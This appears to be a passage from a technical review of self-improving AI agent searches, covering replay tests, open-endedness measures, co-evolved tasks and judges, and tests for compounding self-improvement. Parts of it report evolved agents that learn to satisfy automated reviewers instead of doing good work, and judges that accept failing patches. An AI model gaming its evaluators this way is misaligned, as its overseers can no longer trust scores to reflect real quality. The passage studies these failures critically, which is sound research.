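About 30% of the lines that the searches added restored lines that the same lineage had deleted, typically about five iterations earlier. The paper's main text describes these lines as exact copies, but according to an appendix, the figure also includes lines that differ only in their numbers, as well as changes to comments or spacing. In one search, the model repeatedly deleted and restored the same cooling rate, a constant that controls how quickly the program stops accepting worse solutions. The share of restored lines grew over time in 118 of the 121 searches. Keeping old programs in an archive evidently doesn't stop a model from repeating changes. Pelleriti and colleagues suggest showing the model what earlier edits deleted.

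Adjusting constants was the most common kind of edit, and a standard tuning method could often do it just as well. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of a search and had a language model pick up to eight adjustable constants in each. They then tuned the constants in 24 tests per program with Bayesian optimization, which uses the results so far to choose the next values to try. The tuned program matched or beat the best program of the whole search in 13 of the 15 cases they compared. In one search for a way to spread points in a triangle, 100 iterations reached a score of 0.521, and tuning an intermediate program raised the score to 0.886.

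On these mathematical problems, the later steps in a lineage therefore often added little that tuning could not have added. The search still had to find the intermediate program, and some of its ideas may have come from weaker ancestors. But counting every later edit as a step toward a new design would overstate how much the search discovered.

Coding agents may have fewer constants that affect their scores, so tuning may matter less for them. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* provides a little evidence about agents. It followed a single lineage to make it easier to see which changes caused the gains. Its agents played text-based games, and the largest improvement usually came in the first of five iterations. In Crafter, a survival game, the score during the search rose from 0.166 to 0.578 by the fourth iteration and fell in the fifth. These results are consistent with early edits mattering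 most, but five iterations are too few to show whether a weak design could have become useful much later.

### Replaying a breakthrough

To find out whether improvements in the EvoTrace searches were repeatable, Pelleriti and colleagues built EvoReplay, a tool that restores the conditions under which a program was written. It works as follows:

1. It finds a point where the search produced a new best program.
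2. It retrieves the exact prompt that the model received, including any earlier programs in it.
3. It gives the model this prompt ten times.
4. It tests the ten new programs in the same way as the original and compares their scores.

Pelleriti and colleagues replayed 36 breakthroughs. Almost all the replayed programs ran, but hardly any were identical to the original. The median replay reached 76% of the original's score, and they conclude that the gains are broadly reproducible.

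This conclusion seems too strong, because keeping a share of the score is not the same as keeping that share of the gain. If a parent scored 90 and its child 100, a replay that scored 76 would keep 76% of the child's score but do worse than the parent. In one case the replays reached 96% of the original's score, yet the paper labels the pattern a reversion to the parent. A breakthrough may therefore be partly due to chance.

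### Deleting a stepping stone

A replay repeats one edit, whereas a stepping stone may prove useful only after several. To test whether an agent really was a stepping stone, researchers could delete it and rerun the rest of the search. For the dip at iteration 56 in the Darwin Gödel Machine's tree, the experiment could work like this:

1. Retest the agent and its parent on fresh tasks, to check that the agent really was worse.
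2. Restore the archive as it was just before the search first built on that agent.
3. Continue the search many times with the agent available and many times with it deleted, using the same models and remaining budget.
4. Test the winner of each run on tasks that played no part in the search, and compare the two groups.

If the runs without the agent did just as well, the search had other routes to the gain. If they did worse, the agent mattered, and since it was not the best one available, this would be strong evidence of a stepping-stone effect. Greedy runs from the same starting point would show whether a greedy search could have made up the loss another way.

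Researchers have to compare the groups of new runs with each other, not with the original run. They would choose the agent because its descendants won, so the original run was probably luckier than average. They should also delete other agents with similar scores, to see how much difference losing any agent makes.

Even a real stepping stone might have only a small average effect, because the search may not choose it as a parent. A variant of the experiment could start the search from either the supposed stepping stone or the top scorer, with the same number of turns for each. This would measure how useful each agent is as a parent, regardless of how often the search picks it.

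Nobody appears to have run this experiment on agents. Each group would need about 11 runs, as in the proposed comparison of parent rules. Rerunning the last 24 turns of the Darwin Gödel Machine's search 22 times would cost about $145,000 at the original prices. At the prices Fu and colleagues paid on Polyglot, 22 reruns of that length would cost about $600, not counting the extra tests.

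## Tests of whether an agent search is open-ended

An open-ended search has to keep producing new things, but a family tree only records what a search has produced so far. Zhang and colleagues describe the Darwin Gödel Machine's search as open-ended, although the system never measures how new its agents are. There is no agreed way to measure open-endedness. According to *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025), researchers still disagree about its definition. Some look for growing variety and others for growing complexity.

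### Novelty and learnability for an observer

Hughes and colleagues offer one of the more exact definitions. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which here are agents. An observer studies the first t of them, builds a statistical model and uses it to predict artifact number T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how wrong the prediction is, and E[…] is its average over the system's randomness. The system is open-ended for this observer if its artifacts meet two conditions:

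- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. If the observer stops learning at t, a harder artifact to predict always lies further ahead.
- Learnability: for every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. An observer who has seen more artifacts makes better predictions about later ones.

Suppose an observer's average errors look like this:

| Agents studied | Error on agent 40 | Error on agent 60 | Error on agent 80 |
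|---|---|---|---|
| first 20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| first 40 | – | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| first 60 | – | – | 0.20 |

The errors rise along each row, as novelty requires, and fall down each column, as learnability requires.

A television showing random noise fails the test because the observer soon learns that every value is equally likely, and after that nothing is new. If someone keeps switching the television to unrelated random channels, each channel is new, but the earlier ones don't help the observer predict the next, so the sequence is not learnable. A search that has converged and produces only near-copies of one agent is easy to learn but no longer new.

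Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse could not learn from the designs and a superintelligent alien would find nothing new in them, but the system could be open-ended for an engineering student. What counts as interesting depends on the loss function, which the observer must choose without any knowledge of the system.

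Learnability is a strict condition as written. Every extra artifact has to improve the prediction of every later one, so a single uninformative agent would violate it. A practical test would have to measure whether predictions improve on average.

To apply the definition to the Darwin Gödel Machine's main run, researchers could put its roughly 40 working agents in order and train a model on the first 10, 20 and 30 to predict the chance that each later agent solves each task. Because the definition uses averages over the system's randomness, they would also need to repeat the search, and ten searches would cost about $220,000 at the original prices.

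The test's result could depend on what the observer predicts. An observer who predicts only the total score will see nothing new once scores level off, while one who predicts the exact code may be surprised by every renamed variable.

### Evolutionary activity statistics

Older measures come from artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in computers and other artificial systems. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, track components, such as genotypes or families of species. Each component has a counter that rises by one for every time step it exists, on the reasoning that useful innovations tend to last. They then calculate:

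- diversity, the number of components present
- mean activity, the sum of their counters divided by diversity
- new activity, the sum of the counters that have just reached a level suggesting usefulness, divided by diversity.

Useless components can also last by chance. Bedau and colleagues therefore compare the system with a neutral shadow, a simulation that has the same number of births and deaths at the same times but gives better-adapted components no advantage. A component counts as useful only after it has lasted longer than chance would explain.

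One test sorts systems into three classes: no adaptive activity, bounded activity and unbounded activity. In the unbounded class, diversity keeps growing and new activity stays above zero. The fossil record belongs to this class, but Echo, a simulated world of competing and trading agents, does not.

These statistics work badly if each agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive counts as a component. Maley's *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution* defines a quantity as unbounded if its maximum grows at least in proportion to time. The archive permanently keeps every working agent and gains about one for every two children, so its diversity would pass this test even if every edit were useless. The same rule would keep every agent in the neutral shadow, so those agents would last just as long and the comparison would show no adaptive activity.

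It would be more informative to treat features, such as a new tool, as components and count the later agents that inherit them. Suppose one agent in an archive of ten has a new search tool, and the archive then gains 30 agents that inherit all their parents' tools. If the search chose parents at random, three of the 30 would have the tool on average, and the chance of 20 or more would be below 1 in 2,000. The shadow takes almost no compute to run because its agents are only labels. But a useless feature can also spread if it first appears in a good agent.

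Maley built toy models to see how hard it was to reach the unbounded class. In one, "parasites" with 32-bit genotypes spread across a grid of fixed "hosts" and did better the more closely their bits matched the hosts' bits. This simple model arguably qualified as unbounded, although its new activity was still below the shadow's and Maley had to assume that it would eventually exceed the shadow's. He concluded that open-ended evolution must involve more than unbounded activity.

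### Change, novelty, complexity and ecology

Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues (2019), in *The MODES Toolbox*, treat open-endedness as a matter of degree and measure four aspects of it. They first apply a persistence filter, which keeps only components that still have descendants a set number of generations later. They then measure:

- change, the number of components that pass the filter now but did not at the previous check
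- novelty, the number that have never passed it before
- complexity, the largest number of useful parts in any component, where a part is useful if removing it lowers fitness
- ecology, calculated as −Σ P(c) log₂ P(c), where P(c) is the share of the filtered population made up by component c.

Four equally common components give an ecology of 2 bits, and a population with only one component gives zero.

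A search can keep changing without producing anything new. Dolson and colleagues penalized genomes for resembling others in the population on a set of artificial problems. The penalty increased change but not final novelty, presumably because the population kept returning to earlier genomes. The coding searches that repeatedly restored deleted lines may have done something similar. *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System* (2024) found that novelty, complexity and adaptation were only loosely linked, which is a reason to measure them separately.

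An 80-iteration agent search is very short for these measures. Dolson and colleagues found that a filter generally worked well when its length in generations was about equal to the population size. That would mean 40 generations for an archive of 40 agents. If the search picked parents uniformly at random, the average agent in that archive would be only about three generations from the first agent. A shorter filter would fit the run, but it would let more useless agents through.

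Measuring complexity by removing ten features one at a time from each of 40 agents would take 400 tests, which would cost $140,000 on 60 SWE-bench tasks or $2,000 on 60 Polyglot tasks. Noise would also make a useless feature look useful about 45% of the time, because the agent without it would score lower by chance.

If the components are sets of solved tasks, noise would inflate ecology as well as novelty. Suppose an archive holds 40 identical agents, each with a 50% chance of solving each of ten tasks and always getting the same results on the others. Ecology should be zero because the agents are identical, but almost every copy would solve a different set of tasks, so it would be close to 5.3 bits, the maximum for 40 agents.

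### Counting challenges created and solved

*Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) measures progress by counting new challenges. POET generates obstacle courses together with simulated walking agents that learn to cross them. The count, called ANNECS, includes a course if it is neither too easy nor too hard when tested against all the agents produced so far, and if an agent eventually crosses it.

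The count for the Darwin Gödel Machine stays at zero because the search never creates a task. Researchers could instead count benchmark tasks that an agent solves for the first time. The starting agent solves 20% of 60 SWE-bench tasks, which leaves 48 to solve. But if each of 40 agents has a 5% chance of solving a given task, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. A task should therefore count only if the same agent can solve it repeatedly.

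The fixed benchmark also conflicts with one of four conditions that Soros and Stanley proposed as necessary for open-ended evolution, as Hughes and colleagues report. One condition is that individuals must meet a minimum standard to reproduce. Another, which the benchmark conflicts with, is that new kinds of individuals must create new ways to meet that standard. The Darwin Gödel Machine requires agents to be able to edit code, but its agents don't create new ways for other agents to meet this requirement. In a simulated world where colored circles must find matching surroundings, Soros found strong evidence that both conditions were necessary for continued novelty. Agents that write software may behave differently.

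The table sets out what each test would need for an 80-iteration search.

| Test | Data | Who decides what counts | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty and learnability | code and results of all agents in order, from several searches | the observer, by choosing what to predict | later agents are no harder to predict, or seeing more agents doesn't help |
| Evolutionary activity | each agent's parent and features, and a neutral shadow | whoever lists the features | features spread no further than in the shadow, or new ones stop spreading |
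| MODES | family tree, features and results, and tests with features removed | whoever defines the components and the filter | new kinds of agent stop appearing, or complexity and ecology stop growing |
| ANNECS | generated tasks and the results of all earlier agents on them | whoever sets the limits for too easy and too hard | the count stops rising |

### Whether a distant bound matters

If novelty means a new score or a new set of solved tasks, a search on a fixed benchmark must eventually stop producing it. With 50 tasks, the best score can rise at most 50 times, and there are 2⁵⁰, or about 1.1 quadrillion, possible sets of solved tasks.

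Maley argues that every evolving system has a limit on its diversity. Even the diversity of life on Earth cannot exceed the number of molecules in the planet and its atmosphere. He therefore requires diversity to keep growing only until the system approaches its limits. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* similarly describes biological evolution as "effectively open-ended" because the space of possible organisms is so large.

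By this standard, the limit of 2⁵⁰ is irrelevant, because at the Darwin Gödel Machine's pace of 80 children in two weeks, a search would take over 500 billion years to produce that many agents. The limit on the score is much closer. The best Polyglot agent from Weng and colleagues already scored 88.3%, which leaves less than 12 points to gain. However, most of the 2⁵⁰ sets are not worth reaching, and a search could keep finding new ones for a very long time by failing different easy tasks.

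A measure can also miss novelty. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019) points out that researchers can gather statistics only on kinds of things they have specified in advance. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) argues that any measure based on a current model of an open-ended system's behavior will eventually fail to capture what the system does. For example, a count of editing tools would not show that an agent had begun keeping notes between tasks. But if researchers can change the measure after seeing the results, they can make almost any search look open-ended. To avoid this, they could fix one measure beforehand and report any measures they add later as exploratory.

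### A limit from computability theory

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) proves a limit on agents that rewrite themselves, and the limit does not depend on a benchmark. Let A be all the outside answers an agent can consult, such as a frozen model's replies and test results. Let C(A) be the set of yes-or-no problems that some program with access to A can answer correctly for every input. If the whole process of self-revision always finishes and gives the right answer for every input of a problem, that problem must be in C(A).

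The proof uses a single program with access to A that stores the archive, the current agents and the rules for changing them as data, carries out each revision in turn, and runs the agent that the process finally selects. The complete process can therefore solve only problems that some program with access to A could already solve. This holds for any number of revisions, even if the agent rewrites the part that makes improvements. So no such process can solve the halting problem for programs with access to A, which is to decide for every such program whether it will eventually stop.

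Lu applies the theorem to the Darwin Gödel Machine. If the models, code repositories and tests together form a fixed resource, the search stays within C(A) however large its archive grows. Freezing only the model doesn't guarantee this, because the environment could still supply new information. An agent can also reach problems outside C(A) without changing its code if someone connects it to a source that answers them.

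The theorem does not limit how much better an agent can become in practice, because C(A) ignores time, memory and cost. In one of Lu's examples, an agent computes answers slowly and stores them in a growing table, so it can answer more and more questions quickly without ever leaving C(A). Lu says the result does not show that future gains will be small.

The theorem also gives no reason to prefer greedy search over an archive, or the reverse, since the same limit applies to both. It doesn't rule out open-endedness for a human observer either. A program that kept proving new theorems from fixed axioms could surprise mathematicians for centuries while doing only what a computer can do in principle.

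### What a finite run can show

An experiment could show at most that a search is open-ended up to some time limit, which Hughes and colleagues call finitely open-ended. Even then, the novelty condition needs adjusting, because as written it requires a less predictable agent after every agent, including the last one in the run. Researchers can check only whether prediction errors were still tending to rise when the run ended.

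Dolson and colleagues warn against judging by eye whether a curve is leveling off. They recommend finding the mathematical model that best fits the data and checking whether that model has an upper limit. But data from a short run may fit models with and without a limit equally well. Suppose one search finds n/4 useful features by iteration n, and another finds 60(1 − e^(−n/200)). Their counts differ by less than one feature through iteration 80, when both have found about 20. By iteration 400 the first has found 100 and the second 52, and the second can never exceed 60. Running 400 iterations would cost about $110,000 at the Darwin Gödel Machine's original prices.

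POET is an example of this problem. The original and enhanced versions had similar ANNECS counts early on, but the original's count leveled off after about 20,000 iterations. The enhanced version was still adding courses at 60,000, though slightly more slowly after 30,000. Wang, Lehman and colleagues attribute the slowdown to harder courses that took longer to learn. They expect this count to level off eventually too, because there are only so many obstacle courses that a walker can physically cross.

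An agent search could support a similar claim about a limited period, such as "new kinds of tool were still appearing and spreading faster than chance after 400 iterations." Researchers would have to repeat the search to show that the result was typical, and run it for longer to see whether it continued.

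## Generating tasks together with agents

A fixed set of tasks can stop rewarding new designs long before agents run out of things to learn. Only tasks that some agents solve and others fail help compare designs. Suppose a benchmark has 50 tasks, and the best agents in an archive all solve the same 40 and all fail the same six. Their ranking then depends on the other four, and results on so few tasks can easily come down to luck. An agent that gained a new skill would get no credit for it if none of the 50 tasks required it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a later version of the Darwin Gödel Machine could change its tasks along with its agents.

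A fixed judge can stop being informative in the same way. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) searched for agents that write scientific papers and used a reviewer agent to decide which papers to accept. When they kept the reviewer fixed, the search ended with a writer whose 75 test papers were all accepted, so the reviewer's verdicts could no longer show whether a new writer was better.

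### How POET works

POET, the 2019 algorithm that generates its own obstacle courses, changes the numbers that describe a course, such as the height of its stumps and the width of its gaps, and the weights of the small neural network that controls each two-legged walker. A walker solves a course if it reaches the far end with a score of at least 230. As *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* describes it, a run starts with one flat course and an untrained network, then repeats these steps:

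1. At intervals, POET makes 512 randomly changed copies of courses whose walkers already score at least 200.
2. It rejects a copy if the walker it starts with scores below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy). Courses unlike the existing ones get priority.
3. It trains each walker on its own course. Each training step tries 512 slightly altered versions of the network and shifts the weights toward the ones that scored well.
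4. At intervals, it tests the walkers on each other's courses. If a visiting walker beats the resident one, a copy of the visitor takes over the course.
5. When there are more than 20 courses, it removes the oldest.

POET's filter can accept courses that are slightly too hard for the current walkers. A walker only has to make some progress on a course for POET to accept it and then train the walker there. An earlier method by Brant and Stanley accepted a new maze only if an existing agent could already solve it.

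Transfers from a harder course can even improve results on an easier one. In one POET run, the walker on the flat course learned to shuffle forward without fully standing up. At iteration 400, a copy of it began training on a new course with small stumps, where it eventually learned to stand and jump. At iteration 1,175, POET moved this upright walker back to the flat course, where it replaced the shuffling one and went on to score 349. The shuffling walker reached only 309 when trained for 3,000 iterations without transfers.

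### Evidence from direct training, a curriculum and transfers

The POET paper compares POET with three simpler methods. The first trained new walkers directly on courses that POET had solved, five times each, for up to 16,000 steps. The best scores were 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on high stumps, far below the 230 needed to solve a course. The walkers had learned to stop in front of the obstacles because they lost 100 points for falling. This made the score deceptive, because training on it discouraged the jumps that the walkers needed to learn.

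They then tried a scripted curriculum that started each walker on flat ground and raised the obstacle settings toward a target course, taking another random step whenever the walker scored 200. They ran it five times on each of 18 courses that POET had solved. It often solved courses at the easiest of three difficulty levels but fell well short on the two harder ones.

The comparison favors POET in two ways. The targets were courses that POET had already solved, much as Woolley and Stanley's targets were images that people had already bred. The script also received only as many training steps as POET had spent on the target's direct line of ancestors, excluding those spent on other branches. A person who watched the walkers fail could probably design a better curriculum than a script that only makes obstacles larger.

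The most useful comparison for judging stepping stones is between POET with and without transfers. All three normal runs solved courses at the hardest level, where stumps, gaps and roughness are all large, but none of the three runs without transfers did. With so few runs, a split this clean would arise by chance about 10% of the time. POET's designers report a far smaller p-value for a related measure, how much of the range of possible courses each version covered, but they calculated it from 3,000 sampled points rather than independent runs.

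Transfers were also common. Each normal run made about 19,000 attempts to replace a walker with one from another course, and about half succeeded.

This is stronger evidence than the agents' family trees, because the experiment removed the suspected cause and ran the search again. But it supports keeping varied tasks more than keeping weak designs. Every walker that POET keeps is the best found so far for its own course, so the variety of courses preserves variety among the walkers. A similar search over agents might not need a behavior descriptor to decide which agents to keep.

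### Tasks written by language models

POET can only adjust a few obstacle settings, whereas a language model can write a new task as a program. OMNI, a 2023 system from Jenny Zhang, Clune and others, uses a language model to judge which learnable tasks are also interesting, because selecting tasks by difficulty alone can still allow endless minor variations. Its successor, OMNI-EPIC, also has language models write the code for new environments.

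*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) describes AC/DC, a system that generates tasks for language models while evolving their weights. It starts with at least three models trained from the same base and makes new ones by blending the weights of two parents and adding noise. A larger model, called the scientist, writes the tasks, each with a question, an answer and a Python function that scores responses. It is given an earlier task and asked for a harder, easier or different version, depending on how many models solved the original.

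AC/DC lists which tasks each model solves, as Weng and colleagues do for agents. It always keeps the best model and rates each of the others by its distance from the most similar models that outperform it, so a weaker model can survive by solving different tasks from the stronger ones.

Dai and colleagues then chose small groups of models and tested them on ordinary benchmarks. They measured coverage, which here means the share of questions that at least one model in the group answered correctly. The table shows the change in coverage for groups of eight models.

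| Base model | Compared with one ordinary model asked eight times | Compared with GPT-4o asked once |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | −1.04% | +2.05% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.61% | +6.95% |
| Qwen3 14B | +1.54% | +10.71% |
| DeepSeek V1 7B | +7.04% | −7.72% |

The comparison with GPT-4o favors the groups because they get eight chances. On a question with four choices, eight independent random guesses include the right answer 90% of the time. Asking one ordinary model eight times is a fairer baseline, and without DeepSeek the groups beat this baseline by only about 0.4% on average. When the Qwen2 group had to settle on a single answer, it did 8.84% worse than GPT-4o. These comparisons also don't separate the effect of generating tasks from that of merging models.

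### Changing the judge

The Red Queen Gödel Machine takes its name from a hypothesis in biology that species must keep adapting because their competitors do too. It evolves agent programs, meaning code and prompts, while the model weights stay frozen. It uses the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search, but each program in the archive can contain both an agent that does the work and an agent that judges it. The search proceeds in periods:

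1. One judge stays fixed throughout a period and grades the work of every agent.
2. Meanwhile, the search tests new judges on examples with known answers, such as software patches that have passed or failed tests.
3. At the end of the period, a new judge takes over only if it does better on these examples than the current one. The comparison uses a cautious estimate, so a judge with few results gets little benefit from luck.
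4. If the judge changes, the search deletes all the scores that depended on the old one.

Iacob and colleagues tried this on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks, with GPT-6 Astra as the frozen model. An evolving code reviewer supplemented the benchmark's tests. The best coding agent from this search passed 23 of the 28 held-out tasks (82.1%), compared with 21 (75.0%) for a search without the reviewer. That is a difference of only two tasks, from one search of each kind. On Polyglot, the lead was three tasks out of 166.

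The reviewer's judgment probably doesn't explain the DeepSWE result. The search replaced its reviewer three times before it created the winning agent, and the reviewers until then accepted nearly every patch, whether or not it passed the tests. Only the last reviewer, which came after the winning agent, could tell good patches from bad, and it still accepted only 35.0% of the passing patches and 20.8% of the failing ones. Iacob and colleagues suggest instead that work on the reviewer also improved the coder. Of the accepted patches that changed code, 83% affected code shared by the two agents or changed both of them.

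Paper writing has no benchmark, so the judge matters more. A panel of four automated reviewers accepted 40.5% of the papers from the best evolved writer, compared with 21.8% for a writer from a search with a fixed judge. One panel member came from the same search as the evolved writer, but excluding it left a similar gap, about 44% to 26%. No person reviewed the papers, so the result shows that the writer became better at satisfying automated reviewers, not necessarily at science.

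In another experiment, the search changed the tasks by gradually adding obstacles to the path of a simulated four-legged robot. As in Hyperagents, agents wrote the robot's reward functions. The final test was whether they could write rewards that taught the robot to jump. All five searches with obstacles produced a jumping robot, compared with three of five without, and the mean score was 0.365 with obstacles and 0.306 without. Five searches per version are too few to rule out luck, and people designed the obstacles. But the experiment directly tests whether changing tasks helps agent programs, and the result is encouraging.

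### Changing the opponents

In a competitive game, the opponents are the tasks. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) evolved programs for Core War, the game that Donaghy and Rastogi also used. A frozen language model, GPT-4.1 mini, writes and modifies the programs, but they are not AI agents because they don't call a language model themselves. Each round searches for a program that beats the winners of all earlier rounds, then adds it to the opponents.

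Training against a single fixed opponent produced narrow specialists. Kumar and colleagues ran a separate search against each of 294 programs written by people. Together, the evolved programs beat or tied 96.3% of the human ones, but the average evolved program beat or tied only 27.9%. Over several rounds with changing opponents, the evolved programs did increasingly well against human programs they had never faced.

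However, the programs also became more alike in behavior. Across 96 independent searches, their results against human opponents grew more similar from round to round, although their code remained just as varied. Change within each search also slowed. Kumar and colleagues partly expected this, because each new opponent counts for less as the list grows and would be only one of a hundred by round 100. Changing opponents can therefore make the resulting programs more robust without producing endless variety.

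Kumar and colleagues also tested whether an archive helps within a round. Their search normally uses a MAP-Elites grid based on how much memory a program touches and how many parallel processes it starts. They replaced the grid with a single cell, so the search kept only its best program and always built on that one. Performance fell significantly, especially in later rounds. This test directly compares greedy search with an archive when a language model writes the changes, and the result supports using an archive. However, the test used small game programs, which a computer can test much more easily than agents.

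The systems differ in what they evolve:

| System | What evolves to solve the tasks | What changes about the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| POET | weights of small neural networks | settings of obstacle courses |
| AC/DC | weights of language models | questions, answers and scoring code |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | agent programs | the judge or, in one experiment, the obstacles |
| Digital Red Queen | Core War programs | the opponents |

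None of them writes new programming problems for a coding agent whose own program is evolving, which is what a Darwin Gödel Machine with changing tasks would need.

### How generated tasks go wrong

Most random changes to a task make it too easy or too hard to be useful. POET's score limits of 50 and 300 work because a walker earns points for getting partway along a course. Many programming tasks are scored only as pass or fail, so a task that agents could soon learn to solve may look the same as an impossible one. AC/DC removes tasks that no model solves and restores the earlier versions. But if eight models each have a 5% chance of solving a new task, there is a 66% chance that they all fail and the search loses the task. Repeated attempts or partial credit would reduce this problem.

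A task can have the right difficulty and still add nothing new, so AC/DC finds the three most similar earlier tasks and uses a language model to check whether the new one is different enough.

Wrong answer keys are harder to detect. Suppose ten models attempt a question with a wrong key. Nine give the correct answer and fail, while one gives the wrong answer in the key and passes. The task appears difficult but solvable, so it survives the filter. A search that rewards unusual skills may then favor the one model that was wrong. Dai and colleagues have the scientist model attempt its own tasks and run the scoring code, which catches many broken tasks. But if the scientist misunderstands a problem, it can make the same mistake in the key and in its attempt. A different model or an independent calculation would be a better check. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found many errors even in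 tests written by people.

A search that tests each new program against only the latest winner can keep rediscovering the same three strategies, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Kumar and colleagues counted such triplets and found 77% fewer when each new program faced as many as ten earlier winners instead of one. Opponents from other models may also help. In Donaghy and Rastogi's mixed-model groups, 42% to 48% of the winning programs a search received filled a cell that was empty in its own archive, compared with 9% to 35% in the single-model groups.

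Old scores also become misleading when the tasks change. An agent that scores 60% on today's tasks may be better than one that scored 80% on last month's easier ones, so the search has to retest the agents in its archive before comparing them. At the prices Zhang and colleagues paid, retesting 40 agents on 60 new tasks would cost $14,000 on SWE-bench or $200 on Polyglot. Iacob and colleagues save money by having a new judge grade an old agent's stored work, and only when the search returns to that agent, but this doesn't help with new tasks because the agents have no stored work on them.

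The most serious problem is that generated tasks can drift away from anything people want. If a judge and a worker evolve together, the judge could come to reward qualities that people don't value. The Red Queen Gödel Machine guards against this by testing judges on a fixed set of labeled examples, but a judge that does well on those examples can still judge poorly during the search. On DeepSWE, the early replacement judges all scored higher on the labeled patches than their predecessors but still accepted most of the failing patches that the search produced.

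Adding examples from the search can correct some of these errors, but it requires assumptions about which work is good. In the paper-writing experiment, a reviewer from the search with a fixed judge accepted machine-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues therefore rewarded new reviewers for rejecting machine-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at about the same rate, roughly 30%, but it agreed with the known decisions on human papers only 80% of the time, compared with 88% for the more lenient reviewer. Equal acceptance rates are a sensible goal only if the two kinds of paper are equally good, and people would have to read the papers to find out.

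## Whether self-improving agents compound their gains

An agent compounds its gains if each improvement makes the next one larger or easier to find. For example, a coding agent that writes itself a better editing tool may make fewer mistakes the next time it edits its own code, and so find the next improvement sooner. Ren and colleagues trace the idea to I. J. Good, who suggested in 1966 that machines able to design better machines could set off an "intelligence explosion". In the 1990s, Jürgen Schmidhuber and others built learners that made changes to themselves and undid any that did not lead to a lasting acceleration in reward.

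*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines a system as having a positive recursive gain if it helps produce a successor that can make a similar further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. Recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue across successive systems. A rising score is not enough to show this, because an unchanging editor can also make one improvement after another.

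### How to test for compounding

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) recommends a swap test for the improver, meaning whatever writes the changes to an agent. An early and a late improver from the same search each work on the same starting agent with the same budget. If the late one produces better agents, the search has improved its improver. To show compounding, researchers would have to repeat the test with improvers from several points in the search and find that the gains keep growing.

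Suppose improvers from four points in a search each make ten edits to the same starting agent. The table shows how much each improver might raise the agent's score.

| Improver taken from | Improver never gets better | Improver gets better once | Gains compound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Round 20 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Round 40 | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| Round 60 | 4 | 8 | 13.5 |

The best score in the original search could have kept rising in all three cases.

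Researchers seldom run this test. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of these, 60% tested the result on tasks that had played no part in selection, but only 22% ran independent tests on two or more reruns of the whole process. Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver, 23 reported some related comparison, but only four compared earlier and later improvers from the same start with the same budget.

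### Why rising scores are not enough

Suppose an agent's score rises from 20% to 50% in ten rounds. Either a steady gain of 3 points per round or compound growth of 9.6% per round could produce this rise. At round five, the steady gain predicts a score of 35.0% and the compound growth predicts 31.6%. These predictions are about one standard error apart on 200 tasks. The gap would reach 1.96 standard errors with about 770 tasks, more than the 500 in SWE-bench Verified.

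Even an exact score curve could be misleading about whether gains compound. Scores cannot exceed 100% and the last tasks tend to be the hardest, so the curve may level off while the agent is still getting better at improving itself. Scores can also rise faster for a while with an improver that doesn't change, if one repair makes several others possible.

In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) hoped that their agent, SICA, would compound its gains because better coding skill would help it in later rounds. They tested each version on the same 50 SWE-bench tasks. The first version scored 17%, and the best score rose to 22% in round 3, 38% in round 4, 47% in round 9 and 53% in round 14. After the 16-point gain in round 4, the next two gains were only 9 and 6 points, and each took five rounds.

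These gains don't appear to compound, but they don't rule out compounding. A score near 40% on 50 tasks has a standard error of about 7 points, and SICA's score fell to 27% in round 13, just before its highest result. The search selected agents for low cost and high speed as well as accuracy.

Scores from different systems are no more useful for judging whether gains compound. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists SWE-bench scores from 50.0% for the Darwin Gödel Machine to 78.3% for the Mendel Gödel Machine, but these systems ran on different language models, so better models could explain the rise.

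A search also reuses the same tasks, so lucky scores or adaptation to those tasks can look like self-improvement, as *RRSI* (2026) points out. Chen and colleagues mention a robotics study in which changes to the robot's skills repeatedly passed their tests, but the robot never succeeded at the target task.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine with a fixed editor

The most direct evidence from the Darwin Gödel Machine is a comparison with a version in which the starting agent makes all the changes. That version still keeps an archive, but an improved agent never gets to edit anything. Zhang and colleagues report these results:

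| Measure | Agents edit themselves | Starting agent makes every edit |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench | 50.0% | 39.0% |
| Best score on Polyglot | 38.0% | 28.0% |
| Children able to edit code (SWE-bench) | 51.3% | 32.5% |

The gap on Polyglot is only five tasks out of 50. The gap on SWE-bench is about 2.2 standard errors if both agents took the 200-task test and their results are independent. However, Zhang and colleagues report repeated searches only for the full system on Polyglot. The last row is the most relevant to compounding because it measures the quality of the editing. Out of 80 children, about 41 worked in the full system and 26 in the other system. This difference would be unlikely by chance if the children were independent, but they are not, because one flawed ancestor can spoil many descendants.

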